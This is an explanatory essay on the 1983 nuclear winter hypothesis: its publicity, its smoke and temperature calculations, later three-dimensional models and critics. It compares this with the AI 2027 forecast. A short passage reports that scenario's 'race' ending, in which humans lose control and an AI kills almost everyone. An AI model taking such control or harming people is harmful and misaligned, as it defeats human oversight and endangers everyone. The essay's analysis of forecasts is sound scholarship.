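# The public history of the nuclear winter hypothesis and its use as a comparison for AI catastrophe scenarios

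## How nuclear winter was announced in 1983, and why AI scenarios are compared with it

Nuclear winter is a severe, lasting cooling of the Earth's surface that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. Five American scientists announced the hypothesis in 1983: Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose initials gave the group and its paper the name TTAPS. Sagan, an astronomer known to millions from television, described the result in a Sunday magazine almost eight weeks before the journal *Science* published the paper. Researchers still disagree about how cold it would get, and the early publicity was also criticized. The episode is relevant to a newer kind of public warning, in which forecasters describe step by step how humans could lose control of artificial intelligence within a few years.

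### The smoke and the arms race

A nuclear weapon that explodes over a city sets it on fire, and perhaps 3 percent of what burns turns into smoke, according to the climate scientist Alan Robock in Science Friday's *40 Years Of Sounding The Alarm On Nuclear Winter* (2023). City smoke contains a lot of soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. The heat of the fire carries the smoke upward, and sunlight then warms the soot and lifts it further. Particles in the lower atmosphere last about a week, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years because no rain falls there. As the soot spreads around the globe, it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, while the ground below darkens and cools. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides this chain of events into the war itself, the fires and their fuel, the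 smoke, its rise and its circulation. Nobody can test the whole chain without fighting a nuclear war, so researchers have to work out each link from theory, computer models and comparable events. A mistake about the amount of fuel in a city therefore carries through to the predicted temperature.

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons between them. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) counted about 18,000 of these as strategic, meaning they could reach the other side's homeland, with a combined yield of about 10,000 megatons. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 0.012 megatons. Large crowds were demonstrating against nuclear weapons in America and Britain, and an American movement was campaigning for a "freeze" on building more. According to Smithsonian magazine's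 *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, some officials in the Reagan administration thought a country could win, or at least survive, a nuclear war. Reagan had proposed a space-based shield against missiles that March, and in November the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In this setting, a claim that a nuclear attack would freeze the attacker's own country as well as the victim's had obvious political uses.

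### From a paper on smoke to the cover of Parade

The US National Academy of Sciences had already studied how a nuclear war would affect the climate, in 1975, and had found little cause for concern. Its panel compared the dust and smoke from a war with those of a large volcanic eruption and thought the effect "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", though it did not rule out something more dramatic. The historian Spencer Weart recounts this in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, read the report after sampling smoke from burning forests in Brazil. He thought the panel had concentrated on dust and underestimated the smoke.

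Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks published their own estimate in the journal *Ambio* in 1982, in "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon". They worked out how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke, as Physics Today later explained. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site AZ Quotes, they gave a very loose estimate that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of its normal level. Scouras and colleagues point out that the paper did not deal with temperature.

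Turco and his colleagues took the next step, building on earlier research on Mars and volcanoes. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and Sagan and others could measure how much the dust cooled the surface. Pollack, Toon and Sagan then applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth. Turco, who worked at the research firm R&D Associates, knew about the effects of nuclear weapons. The group began by studying dust and added smoke after hearing about the *Ambio* paper. Turco also came up with the name "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

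Three of Sagan's four colleagues on the paper, all but Turco, worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who got the director to drop his objections. Smithsonian magazine also reports the view of the writer David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's. Grinspoon thinks that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper, and that the group needed him for the controversy they expected.

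The nuclear winter paper circulated in draft in the spring of 1983. Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from April 22 to 26, and a group of 40 biologists met that month to consider how a nuclear winter would affect living things. Also in April, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public-relations firm, Porter & Novelli Associates. The organisers had therefore committed to a launch at about the time that outside scientists first checked the draft as a group.

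The conference organisers paid for the campaign, which cost $100,000. These details come from *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, but the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, gave the cost himself in an interview with a journal for science writers. The money went on publicising the issue and the conference, including efforts to get coverage from *Parade* and the television host Phil Donahue. Porter thought the American invasion of Grenada a few days before the conference had also helped, because reporters who could not get near the fighting came home and needed something else to write about. According to the article, a paid campaign that began before the study was published resembled stock-market manipulation more than science.

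*Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, went out to more than 10 million Americans on October 30, 1983. Its cover showed a globe half in grey shadow and carried the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. The conference was held in Washington over the next two days, October 31 and November 1. About 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Four Soviet scientists joined by satellite from Moscow and said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss the idea as one side's propaganda, but it was weaker as scientific support, since Sagan himself called one of the Soviet simulations "still very crude". Sagan told the audience that the consequences might be "absolutely devastating for nations far removed from the conflict", in a clip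 that Retro Report later used.

*Science* published the TTAPS paper on December 23, together with a companion paper by the biologists. Sagan's long policy essay appeared in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that diplomats and officials read. He proposed cutting the arsenals below a "crude threshold" for climatic catastrophe, which he put at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. According to Weart, the scientists worked "mainly for public consumption" and with arms control as their explicit aim. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, wrote that political interests seemed to have affected how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the assumptions in the models, and the criticisms too.

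### What each audience read

The magazine article and the scientific paper described the same work with different degrees of confidence. In the second sentence of the abstract of *Nuclear Winter*, the scientific paper, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) called their results "necessarily imprecise" because they could not know what kind of war would occur and were unsure of the physical quantities. They still judged the likeliest effects "serious". The abstract said land temperatures could reach between −15°C and −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons. Sagan's *Parade* article, also titled *Nuclear Winter* (1983), gave one figure for the main case, −25°C, the cold end of that range.

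The statements about human survival differ more. The biologists wrote in *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983) that extinction of the human species "cannot be excluded". In *Parade* this became "a real possibility", and the reader learned that there was "little question" that global civilisation would be destroyed. (Smithsonian magazine attributes the extinction line to TTAPS, but Sagan credited it to the biologists' paper, of which he was also an author. It is an ecological judgement built on top of the climate calculation.)

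Sagan's *Parade* and *Foreign Affairs* pieces also differ on two smaller points. He told *Parade* readers that the team's job included figuring out how the particles "spread in longitude and latitude", but wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the detailed calculations "neglect the spreading in latitude and longitude", because the model followed particles only up and down. He also gave the yield of a "more or less typical" strategic warhead as 2 megatons in *Parade*, but put a typical thermonuclear weapon at about half a megaton in *Foreign Affairs*. His own totals, 10,000 megatons over 18,000 warheads, support the lower number. Neither slip changes the predicted cooling, but both made the *Parade* account firmer or more frightening than the one he gave to foreign policy specialists.

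Sagan told *Parade* readers about some of the doubts. He wrote that nobody knew how many weapons a real war would use, that the problem could only be treated theoretically, and that the effects might "conceivably" be more modest than calculated. But he immediately added that further harmful effects, which no one had yet recognised, were "even likely". He was more exact in the essay, where he wrote that preliminary estimates suggested atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent. He left this correction out of his later discussion to keep "a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have made the cold last longer.

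Sagan began his *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters. But in *Parade* he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it is more conservative to assume that things will turn out better than calculated or worse. Weart compares this with a 1939 argument between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare. A scientist can follow Fermi's rule when estimating a temperature and Szilard's when deciding what to do about it, but it is a problem if readers cannot tell which rule produced a published number.

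### AI 2027 and the kinds of claim

On April 3, 2025, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story with specific dates about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to machines that do AI research better than people. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and the AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending, people manage to stay in charge. The writers called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

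The AI warning resembles the nuclear winter warning in how it was built. In both cases, a small group linked a series of uncertain modelled steps and turned the result into a story for the public about a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Both groups also had a gifted populariser. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the AI material "in an engaging style", much as Sagan wrote up the physics for *Parade*. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves likened predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting how a third world war in that year would go, and called the task impossible but worth attempting.

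The two groups were less alike in what they asserted. A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold, and it may come with no probability. The 5,000-megaton war at the centre of the TTAPS study was one of several dozen scenarios it modelled, and the study did not need to claim that any particular one would happen. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or about how likely it is, usually by some date, so it can eventually be checked. A conditional claim is about what would follow *if* something else happened first, so "If these cities burn, the continents will freeze" can be true even if no city ever burns.

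Nuclear winter is mainly a conditional claim. Leaving aside other causes of such a cooling, its overall probability is a product:

P(nuclear winter) = P(nuclear war) × P(severe cooling, given the war)

The climate models bear only on the second factor, so decades without a nuclear war do not count against TTAPS, and a critic who calls its claims exaggerated has to say which factor is too high. The wording of the condition also matters. When Sagan told *Parade* readers that "even small nuclear wars" could be devastating, his example was a 100-megaton war that used under one percent of the world's arsenals but set off 1,000 warheads over the centres of 100 cities. Such a war is small in explosive power but about as bad as possible in the smoke it produces. Sagan also did not always keep to conditionals. Near the end of the article he wrote, "I do not think our luck can hold forever", which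 is a forecast of war that nothing in the climate model supports.

*AI 2027* is much closer to a forecast, since it gives dates throughout. Readers could still read more into the dates than the authors intended. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at everything), and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. When the possible dates extend far into the future, the most likely year can come well before the median, so a person can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect it to pass without AGI.

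Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full, because each uncertain turn lowers the chance of the whole. If a story has six turns, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The final outcome may be more likely than that, because the world could get there by a route the story leaves out. *AI 2027* also makes conditional claims. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises and diverge depending on what people decide to do. A reader could accept that part and reject the dates, or the reverse.

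Several questions need evidence. How much smoke would a nuclear war produce, how cold would it get, and have better models and studies of real fires supported the 1983 estimates? Where did the dates in the AI scenarios come from, and how accurate have they been so far? Did the vivid presentation change what people believed or what governments did, and did people trust the scientists less when some later estimates were milder? How much can anyone learn about a technology that companies are building now from one episode about a war that has not happened?

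## The 1983 calculation and what it rested on

The TTAPS calculation began with a war and ended with a temperature, and the shakiest part of it lay in between, in the estimate of smoke. Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear Winter: A Matter of Degrees*, reduced that part to one multiplication:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × smoke per unit of fuel × share left after "black rain"

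The last factor is there because a large fire can make its own rain cloud, which washes some of the soot straight back down, as happened at Hiroshima.

### From warheads to smoke

In the baseline war, the two sides set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. Explosions at ground level, mostly against hard targets such as missile silos, made up about 57 percent of the yield and threw up dust. Explosions in the air over cities and industry made up a fifth, or 1,000 megatons. The TTAPS group assumed that 240,000 square kilometres of city and 500,000 of forest would burn. In the inner 5 percent of the urban area, they expected firestorms, which are fires so intense that the rising column of hot air pulls in air from all sides. They assumed that everything combustible would burn there, and that half of the fuel would burn in the rest of the urban area.

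Levi and Rothman give these values for the baseline:

| | Forest | City centres | Rest of the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (g per cm²) | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Smoke per gram of fuel (g) | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Share left after black rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

In the last column, 228,000 square kilometres at 1.5 grams per square centimetre comes to about 3,400 teragrams (Tg) of burned material. A teragram is a million metric tons. Multiplying by 0.045 and then by 0.75 gives 115 Tg of smoke. The three columns add up to 210 Tg, and smouldering fires brought the group's own total to about 225 Tg. More than half of it came from the outer parts of cities, although people tend to picture the firestorms in the centres.

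The urban area burned matters most among these numbers, and Levi and Rothman thought the assumed figure very improbable. It meant spreading 1,000 megatons evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries, which would probably take a deliberate policy on both sides of burning the enemy's cities. Real targeting would put many warheads on the same place. Levi and Rothman cited an estimate of 60 for Moscow alone, and they allowed for overlap that could cut the burned area to a quarter. Researchers estimated the fuel in a city from a few surveys of the contents of American buildings and some guesses about building height and density. They estimated the smoke from small laboratory fires and deliberate burns of forest material, and they had very little evidence on black rain.

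The forest figure was a rough guess and probably too high. A later, more detailed study found that an attack of 4,100 megatons on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, even in the worst season. Using that area in the table cuts the forest smoke from 81 Tg to about 11 and the total by a third. It does not change the urban smoke, so the argument over nuclear winter soon became mostly about cities.

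### From smoke to darkness

How long smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the TTAPS baseline, most of it went into the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain normally removes smoke within a few weeks. Only firestorms were likely to push soot into the stratosphere, and they produced little of the smoke, as the table shows. But the fireballs of the ground bursts carried a good deal of fine dust into the stratosphere, where it could stay for more than a year. In the 1983 results, smoke therefore caused the deep cold and dust made it last. In the usual account today, which comes from later models, soot that rises into the stratosphere does both.

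The smoke's opacity can be calculated from its mass and how much light each gram absorbs. Each gram of smoke in the baseline absorbed as much light as a black disc of 2 square metres. If 210 Tg of smoke were spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of about 255 million square kilometres, the discs would cover it 1.6 times over. The absorption optical depth is therefore 1.6. Smoke also scatters light out of the direct beam, so the full optical depth is larger.

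The fraction of direct sunlight that gets through a layer with the sun overhead is

direct light = exp(−optical depth)

At an optical depth of 4, about 1.8 percent of the direct beam reaches the ground, compared with about 13.5 percent at a depth of 2. Halving the smoke therefore makes the direct light more than seven times as strong. Some scattered light also reaches the ground in both cases, so the total light is higher than these figures and increases by a factor of less than seven.

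The four factors in the smoke estimate are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If each true value is 20 percent below the assumed one, which would be a small error for numbers of this kind, the true amount of smoke is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the estimate. An optical depth of 4 then falls to 1.6, and the direct light rises from under 2 percent to about 19 percent. If each true value is 20 percent above the assumed one, the smoke roughly doubles and almost no direct light gets through.

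Reducing the depth from 4 to 2 lets through seven times as much direct sunlight, but it does not reduce the cooling sevenfold, because the ground still loses 86 percent of that light, compared with 98 percent at a depth of 4. The difference could be decisive for plants, since Sagan noted that many of them can barely make as much food as they use at a few percent of normal light. For temperature, the inputs matter most where the smoke is thinner. Going from a depth of 1 to 0.5 raises direct light from 37 to 61 percent of normal, a larger gain than going from 4 to 2. A big overestimate of the smoke might therefore have little effect on the temperature prediction if the true amount is still enormous, but a large effect if it is moderate.

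Levi and Rothman tried to put a range on the total. They chose limits for each factor, treated every value between the limits as equally likely, and arrived at 4 to 318 Tg. A study by the National Academy of Sciences gave 20 to 650 Tg around a central figure of 180. With the TTAPS absorption value and an even spread, 4 Tg of smoke would absorb about 3 percent of the light from an overhead sun and 318 Tg would absorb about 92 percent. The first would be hard to notice from the ground. (The figure of 4 Tg should not be taken too literally. It seems to come from subtracting two standard deviations from an average of 161 Tg, and a product of several uncertain factors is not spread symmetrically about its average.)

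### One column of air

The TTAPS group calculated the temperature with a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air divided into layers, with one value for each layer. The model calculates how sunlight travels down through the column, how heat radiates back up, and how air mixes between the layers. Since there is only one column, nothing can move sideways. In the model, smoke covers the whole hemisphere evenly from the start, and one temperature represents all the land.

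With the baseline smoke and dust, the land in this model cooled by about 30°C in the first 20 days and was still colder than normal after a year. With dust but no smoke, it cooled by at most 7°C, although several degrees of that cooling remained after 300 days.

The 30°C figure applied to a planet without oceans. Water holds so much heat that the sea would cool by only a few degrees, and winds off the sea would warm the land. From runs with an ocean surface, the TTAPS group estimated that the temperature drop would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of a continent (roughly 21°C) and 70 percent smaller near a coast (roughly 9°C). According to Martin, they discussed this effect in the text of the paper, but most readers and commentators relied on the tables and the abstract, which highlighted the severe results for land.

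Patchy smoke lets through more light than the same smoke spread evenly. An even layer with an optical depth of 2 passes 13.5 percent of the direct beam. If the same smoke covers half the area at a depth of 4 and leaves the other half clear, about 51 percent gets through on average. People under the thick half would get less light, but the hemisphere as a whole would receive nearly four times as much direct sunlight. Real smoke would start as plumes over the burning cities and take a week or two to spread around the globe, so assuming an instant, even layer made the calculated first days too dark on average.

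The model also used sunlight averaged over the year, so it had no seasons. This hides a large difference between January and July, because northern continents receive little sunlight in January and so have less to lose.

Rain could make the cooling shorter or longer than calculated. Sagan acknowledged that weather systems might carry smoke to places where rain would remove it sooner. He also noted that the calculation let rain remove particles from the whole troposphere, although the upper troposphere may be very dry. And once smoke has warmed the air above and chilled the ground below, the air stops overturning, much as in the stratosphere, and particles sink more slowly. If so, the cold might last for more than a year. A model of a single column of air with a fixed rate of rainout cannot determine which of these effects is stronger.

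### One hundred megatons on city centres

The paper's most quoted result came from the small war that Sagan had described in *Parade*, in which 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megatons each exploded over city centres. The attack used 2 percent of the baseline yield but produced about 60 percent as much smoke, some 135 Tg, and equally sharp cooling. It produced no long-lasting dust because there were no ground bursts. Turco and colleagues concluded in the abstract that the yield needed for major climate effects might be very low, since about 100 megatons over major urban centres could produce average optical depths above 2 for weeks.

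All this smoke came partly from aiming every warhead at the places with the most to burn. Levi and Rothman compared the inputs with those of the baseline and found that the TTAPS group had also changed them. The group doubled the fuel per unit of area in city centres, doubled the share of a city that counts as centre, and more than doubled the smoke that each gram of fuel leaves in the air. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold. With the baseline inputs, burning the city centres would have produced about 14 Tg.

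The higher values are not absurd for the densest districts of the largest cities, but a reader comparing the two wars will think that only the targets have changed. The number of cities is also easy to get wrong. Sagan described the case as an attack on 100 major cities, whereas Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area, roughly 24,000 square kilometres, was about a tenth of the urban area of 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. Fitting that area into 100 cities would require 240 square kilometres of dense centre in each, as much as the entire area of an average city in the baseline. The biggest cities are larger than average, but that is still a large area for a dense centre.

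### The uncertainties the authors stated

Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications" of what a war would do. The group dealt with this uncertainty mainly by running several dozen cases. "Nominal" cases used the values they thought most likely for factors such as dust particle size and firestorm frequency, while "severe" cases used worse values they still considered plausible. In the severe 10,000-megaton case, average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about 0.1 percent of normal, compared with a few percent in the baseline.

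Running many cases helps show which inputs matter, but it cannot reveal an error that all the cases share, such as the missing winds. It can also make a result look more robust than it is if the cases are too much alike. Martin argued that the TTAPS wars differed widely in megatons but much less in soot, so nuclear winter seemed to follow from almost any of them. With a wide spread of soot, the result would have looked far more sensitive to what the warheads hit. The dust-only runs were an exception, and their much smaller cooling supports his argument.

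### Sagan's threshold

Sagan used the results to derive a threshold for arms control of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. He expected only minor effects below it and a rapid increase above it. According to a footnote, the threshold corresponds to about 100 Tg of smoke entering the troposphere more or less all at once.

The formula for light has no such threshold. With the baseline absorption value, and counting absorption alone, an even layer of 50 Tg lets through about 68 percent of the light from an overhead sun. The figure falls to 46 percent at 100 Tg, 31 percent at 150 Tg and 21 percent at 200 Tg. The curve is smooth and steepest at the start. A threshold could still come from a later effect, such as crops failing below certain temperatures. Sagan reported that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. But someone then has to choose how much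 damage counts as a catastrophe, because the light calculation doesn't determine that.

Sagan also needed to estimate how much smoke the warheads would make. If 1,000 warheads make 135 Tg, as in the attack on city centres, about 740 are enough to reach 100 Tg, which is well within his range. With the baseline inputs for city centres, the same 1,000 warheads make only about 14 Tg. The threshold therefore depends on how much smoke the warheads are assumed to make, and Sagan partly acknowledged this. He limited the threshold to arsenals with roughly the existing mix of yields, and thought that even several thousand small weapons exploding underground might not cause a nuclear winter.

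The difficulty is greatest in Sagan's argument about a first strike. He estimated that a convincing surprise attack on land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. Since this was near or above the threshold, he concluded that such an attack would be national suicide even if the victim never fired back. But most of those warheads would be aimed at silos and bases, many of them surrounded by farmland and brush. His conclusion therefore depends on how many fires would spread to forests and nearby towns, or else on the dust, which cooled the land by 7°C at most in the run without smoke. That cooling would still be terrible for farming (he noted that 1°C would nearly wipe out Canadian wheat), but it would be less severe than the freezing and darkness of the baseline case.

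Martin observed that a sharp threshold is convenient for policy, because it gives governments a target for cutting their arsenals, and that later researchers rejected or qualified the idea. The threshold is much easier to defend as a safety limit than as an estimate of the point at which the climate would collapse. A safety limit is meant to prevent a nuclear winter even under pessimistic assumptions, so it should be based on them, and 500 warheads is then a defensible place to start.

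### Human extinction

The companion paper on biology, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, by Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, went furthest beyond the calculation by stating that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Its official record describes the conclusions as the consensus of a meeting, so they are the judgement of experts who had been given the TTAPS results, not the output of a model.

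According to Martin, the biologists took as their reference a more severe war than the baseline, with 10,000 megatons, 16,160 explosions and pessimistic values for the unknowns. He repeats an explanation from the climate scientist Michael MacCracken. The TTAPS draft had a baseline of 10,000 megatons, but after receiving comments the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke and cut the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, leaving the baseline results the same, but the biologists' scenario now corresponded to one of the extreme cases. The biologists defended their choice by saying that decision-makers should know about the wars most likely to cause long-term harm. That is a fair reason to study the worst case, as long as it isn't mistaken for the expected one.

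Martin says that they then extended the cold to the rest of the world by applying the land temperatures from the TTAPS model to the whole globe. The model simulated a single column of air, so it could not show whether smoke would cross the equator, and the 30°C figure left out the oceans, which cover most of the Southern Hemisphere. The abstract of *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* makes the global damage conditional on the Southern Hemisphere being affected too, which it says "now seems possible".

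The biologists then had to judge how cold, darkness, radiation, toxic smoke and later ultraviolet light would together affect living things. Sagan admitted that nobody had tested this combination, even in an aquarium. In the paper's abstract, the loss of a large fraction of species only "seems possible". A longer passage that Sagan quotes from the paper goes further, describing environmental changes big enough to cause a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs as "likely" in "almost any realistic case" of a superpower war.

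A mass extinction does not have to include humans. Our species would go extinct only if every group of survivors died, including people on islands, people with stored food and people far from any target. Martin complained that the biologists listed dangers without explaining how everyone could die, and that they raised human extinction only in the summary and the conclusion. They also left out obvious ways of coping, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. His counterexample was Tasmania, an island in the Southern Hemisphere with a modest population, plenty of hydroelectric power and many sheep.

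One example cannot prove that people would survive, since radiation, disease or some unknown interaction might also reach Tasmania. But "cannot be excluded" is a very easy standard to meet. It gives no probability and holds as long as nobody can rule the outcome out, which nobody could in 1983. To make the stronger case, the biologists would have needed to show that no such refuge would last. The TTAPS results suggest otherwise, because the sea would cool by only a few degrees and places near it would cool far less than the interior of a continent.

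## Three-dimensional models and the "nuclear autumn" reappraisal, 1984–1990

The 1983 calculation modelled a single column of air, with no coasts, winds or seasons. Three-dimensional climate models, which include all three, divide the global atmosphere into boxes and calculate, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring boxes. Vladimir Aleksandrov in Moscow had tried modelling nuclear smoke this way in 1983, on a computer with less memory than an IBM PC. American laboratories had much better computers and began publishing their results in March 1984. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988) reviewed these studies for the US Air Force and compared their results.

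### Oceans and seasons

Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) modelled a uniform belt of smoke around the globe between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometres up, with an absorption optical depth of 3. If each gram absorbs as much light as TTAPS assumed, that is about 140 Tg of smoke. The model did not let wind move the smoke or rain remove it, so the experiment tested only the smoke's effect on the weather.

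Ten to fifteen days after the smoke appeared, land inside the belt averaged 25°C colder than normal in July, 18°C in April and 4°C in January. By the tenth day of the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees had dropped below freezing. Western Europe and the western United States, which get their air from the sea, cooled much less. Some of the ocean's warmth also travelled far inland, flowing above the cold surface layer and then mixing downward.

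The TTAPS group had estimated in its paper that oceans would reduce the cooling in the middle of a continent from 30°C to about 21°C. NCAR's estimate of the cooling in July was at least as large. The large difference was in January. The 1983 model had no seasons, so it could not show this.

### Smoke that moves

Thompson next let the model's winds carry the smoke, in a study published in 1985. He released 180 Tg of smoke over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries across two days, at heights of up to 7 kilometres. Ten days into the July run, there was some smoke almost everywhere north of 10 degrees north, though it was more than ten times as thick in some places as in others. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted part of it above 20 kilometres, and high-altitude winds carried it as far as 30 degrees south. When Thompson released all the smoke in the lowest 2 kilometres, it took about five days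 to rise, after which the results were similar.

He also tried a third of this amount and three times as much. Northern land cooled by 14°C with 60 Tg, 23°C with 180 Tg and 26°C with 540 Tg. The first 60 Tg caused most of the cooling, and the last 360 Tg added only 3°C because little sunlight was still reaching the ground. This version of the model did not simulate the removal of smoke, so the cooling was probably somewhat too large.

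Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory added the missing effect of rain to NCAR's model by letting its simulated rain and snow wash out smoke. They also increased the number of layers from 9 to 20. Their main case used 170 Tg of smoke. In the July simulation, rain removed 40 percent of the smoke in the first six days. But by the fortieth day, 36 percent, about 61 Tg, was still in the air and was disappearing at only 0.6 percent a day. At that rate, half of the remaining smoke would be gone in about four months.

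The soot stayed aloft longer because its heating lowered the tropopause, the boundary between the weather below and the stratosphere above. The soot warmed the air at 15 kilometres by about 60°C near the equator and 100°C in the Arctic, which created a new tropopause 5 to 7 kilometres below the normal one. This left smoke in the stratosphere, above the rain. When Malone's group checked the explanation by running the model with the same mass of particles that did not absorb sunlight, rain removed nearly all of them.

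These runs partly settled whether rain would shorten the cold or stable air would prolong it. In January, rain removed most of the smoke, leaving only 14 percent after 40 days, or 4 percent if the smoke started low. Rain also removed most of a small July injection of 5 Tg, leaving 7 percent. With 60 Tg or more in July, a large share of the smoke escaped removal. Cooling of northern land in the first two weeks of July averaged 10°C for 60 Tg, 20°C for 170 Tg and 30°C for 500 Tg.

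The three-dimensional models of the time were still typically off by 30 to 50 percent on rainfall in a normal atmosphere, let alone one full of soot. A group using a different model, from Oregon State University, set up its physics to imitate Covey's experiment and got about 7°C more cooling. They suspected that the NCAR model mixed too much warmth down to the ground, which had also worried Covey's group.

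### Two large reviews

Early in 1983, before TTAPS published, the Defense Department asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to assess the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The council's committee considered a war of 6,500 megatons and assumed that rain would immediately remove half the smoke. It calculated that the rest could block 99 percent of sunlight within days, according to the 1985 *Reason* article. In the preface to the committee's report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), council chairman Frank Press wrote of "profound gaps in existing knowledge" and called the report an "interim statement".

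Sagan took the study as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the committee, objected in a letter to the *New York Times* that the study had emphasised very large uncertainties. He wrote that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled".

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, made a broader study that aimed for a "middle ground" between the mildest and worst cases. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* describes a war of about 6,000 megatons and more than 12,000 warheads that leaves 50 to 150 Tg of smoke in the air after the first rain. Continental land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40°C within days if the war came between spring and early autumn. Average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could fall to those of "fall or early winter" for weeks or more. After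 that, smoke high in the atmosphere might keep the globe several degrees colder for months to years.

Neither review was fully independent of the original work. Turco and Toon sat on the American committee, and Turco and Ackerman co-wrote SCOPE's volume on the atmosphere. Turco argued in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986) that both reviews had found nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and that, when properly compared, the newer models gave cooling very similar to that in his own.

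### The objections of Singer, Maddox and Teller

Fred Singer, a physicist at the University of Virginia, doubted that the ground would cool at all. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984, and in *Nature* that summer, that although smoke blocks sunlight, smoke, dust, water vapour and gases from the fires can also trap the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. Thompson, Schneider and Covey replied that fresh smoke particles, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, are too small to trap much infrared, even after clumping to two or three times that size. They added that the fires would produce too little gas to matter, and that the effect of the water vapour would fall to a hundredth of its early level once it had spread over the hemisphere.

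The infrared effect was larger than this reply suggested. When the NCAR group added it to their model, the land was about 6°C warmer. Ramaswamy and Kiehl found a difference of about 7°C with a single-column model, in a case where soot alone had cooled the surface by 32°C. Singer was wrong about the direction of the temperature change, but he had identified a real omission, which TTAPS had also dismissed as too small to matter.

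His argument about smouldering fires was weaker. He calculated that burning an ounce of fuel per square foot each day would release 50 watts per square metre, several times the 8 watts of sunlight that reached the ground at the darkest point in the TTAPS study. That could be true close to a fire, but Thompson and his colleagues estimated that the heat would average 1 watt per square metre over all land between 30 and 70 degrees north, compared with 200 to 300 watts of lost sunlight.

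Singer also expected the sun-warmed smoke to produce clouds whose rain would wash it out of the air. The NCAR group accepted that the air would rise but doubted that it would be moist enough to form clouds. At the British Meteorological Office, Golding and colleagues tested the idea in a model with grid points 15 kilometres apart, compared with hundreds of kilometres in the global models. Within 12 simulated hours, a smoke plume 150 kilometres wide produced clouds with enough water to make rain. These clouds did not form without the smoke. But the rain would have evaporated in the dry air below, and the model did not simulate water picking up smoke, so it remained unclear how much soot such clouds would remove.

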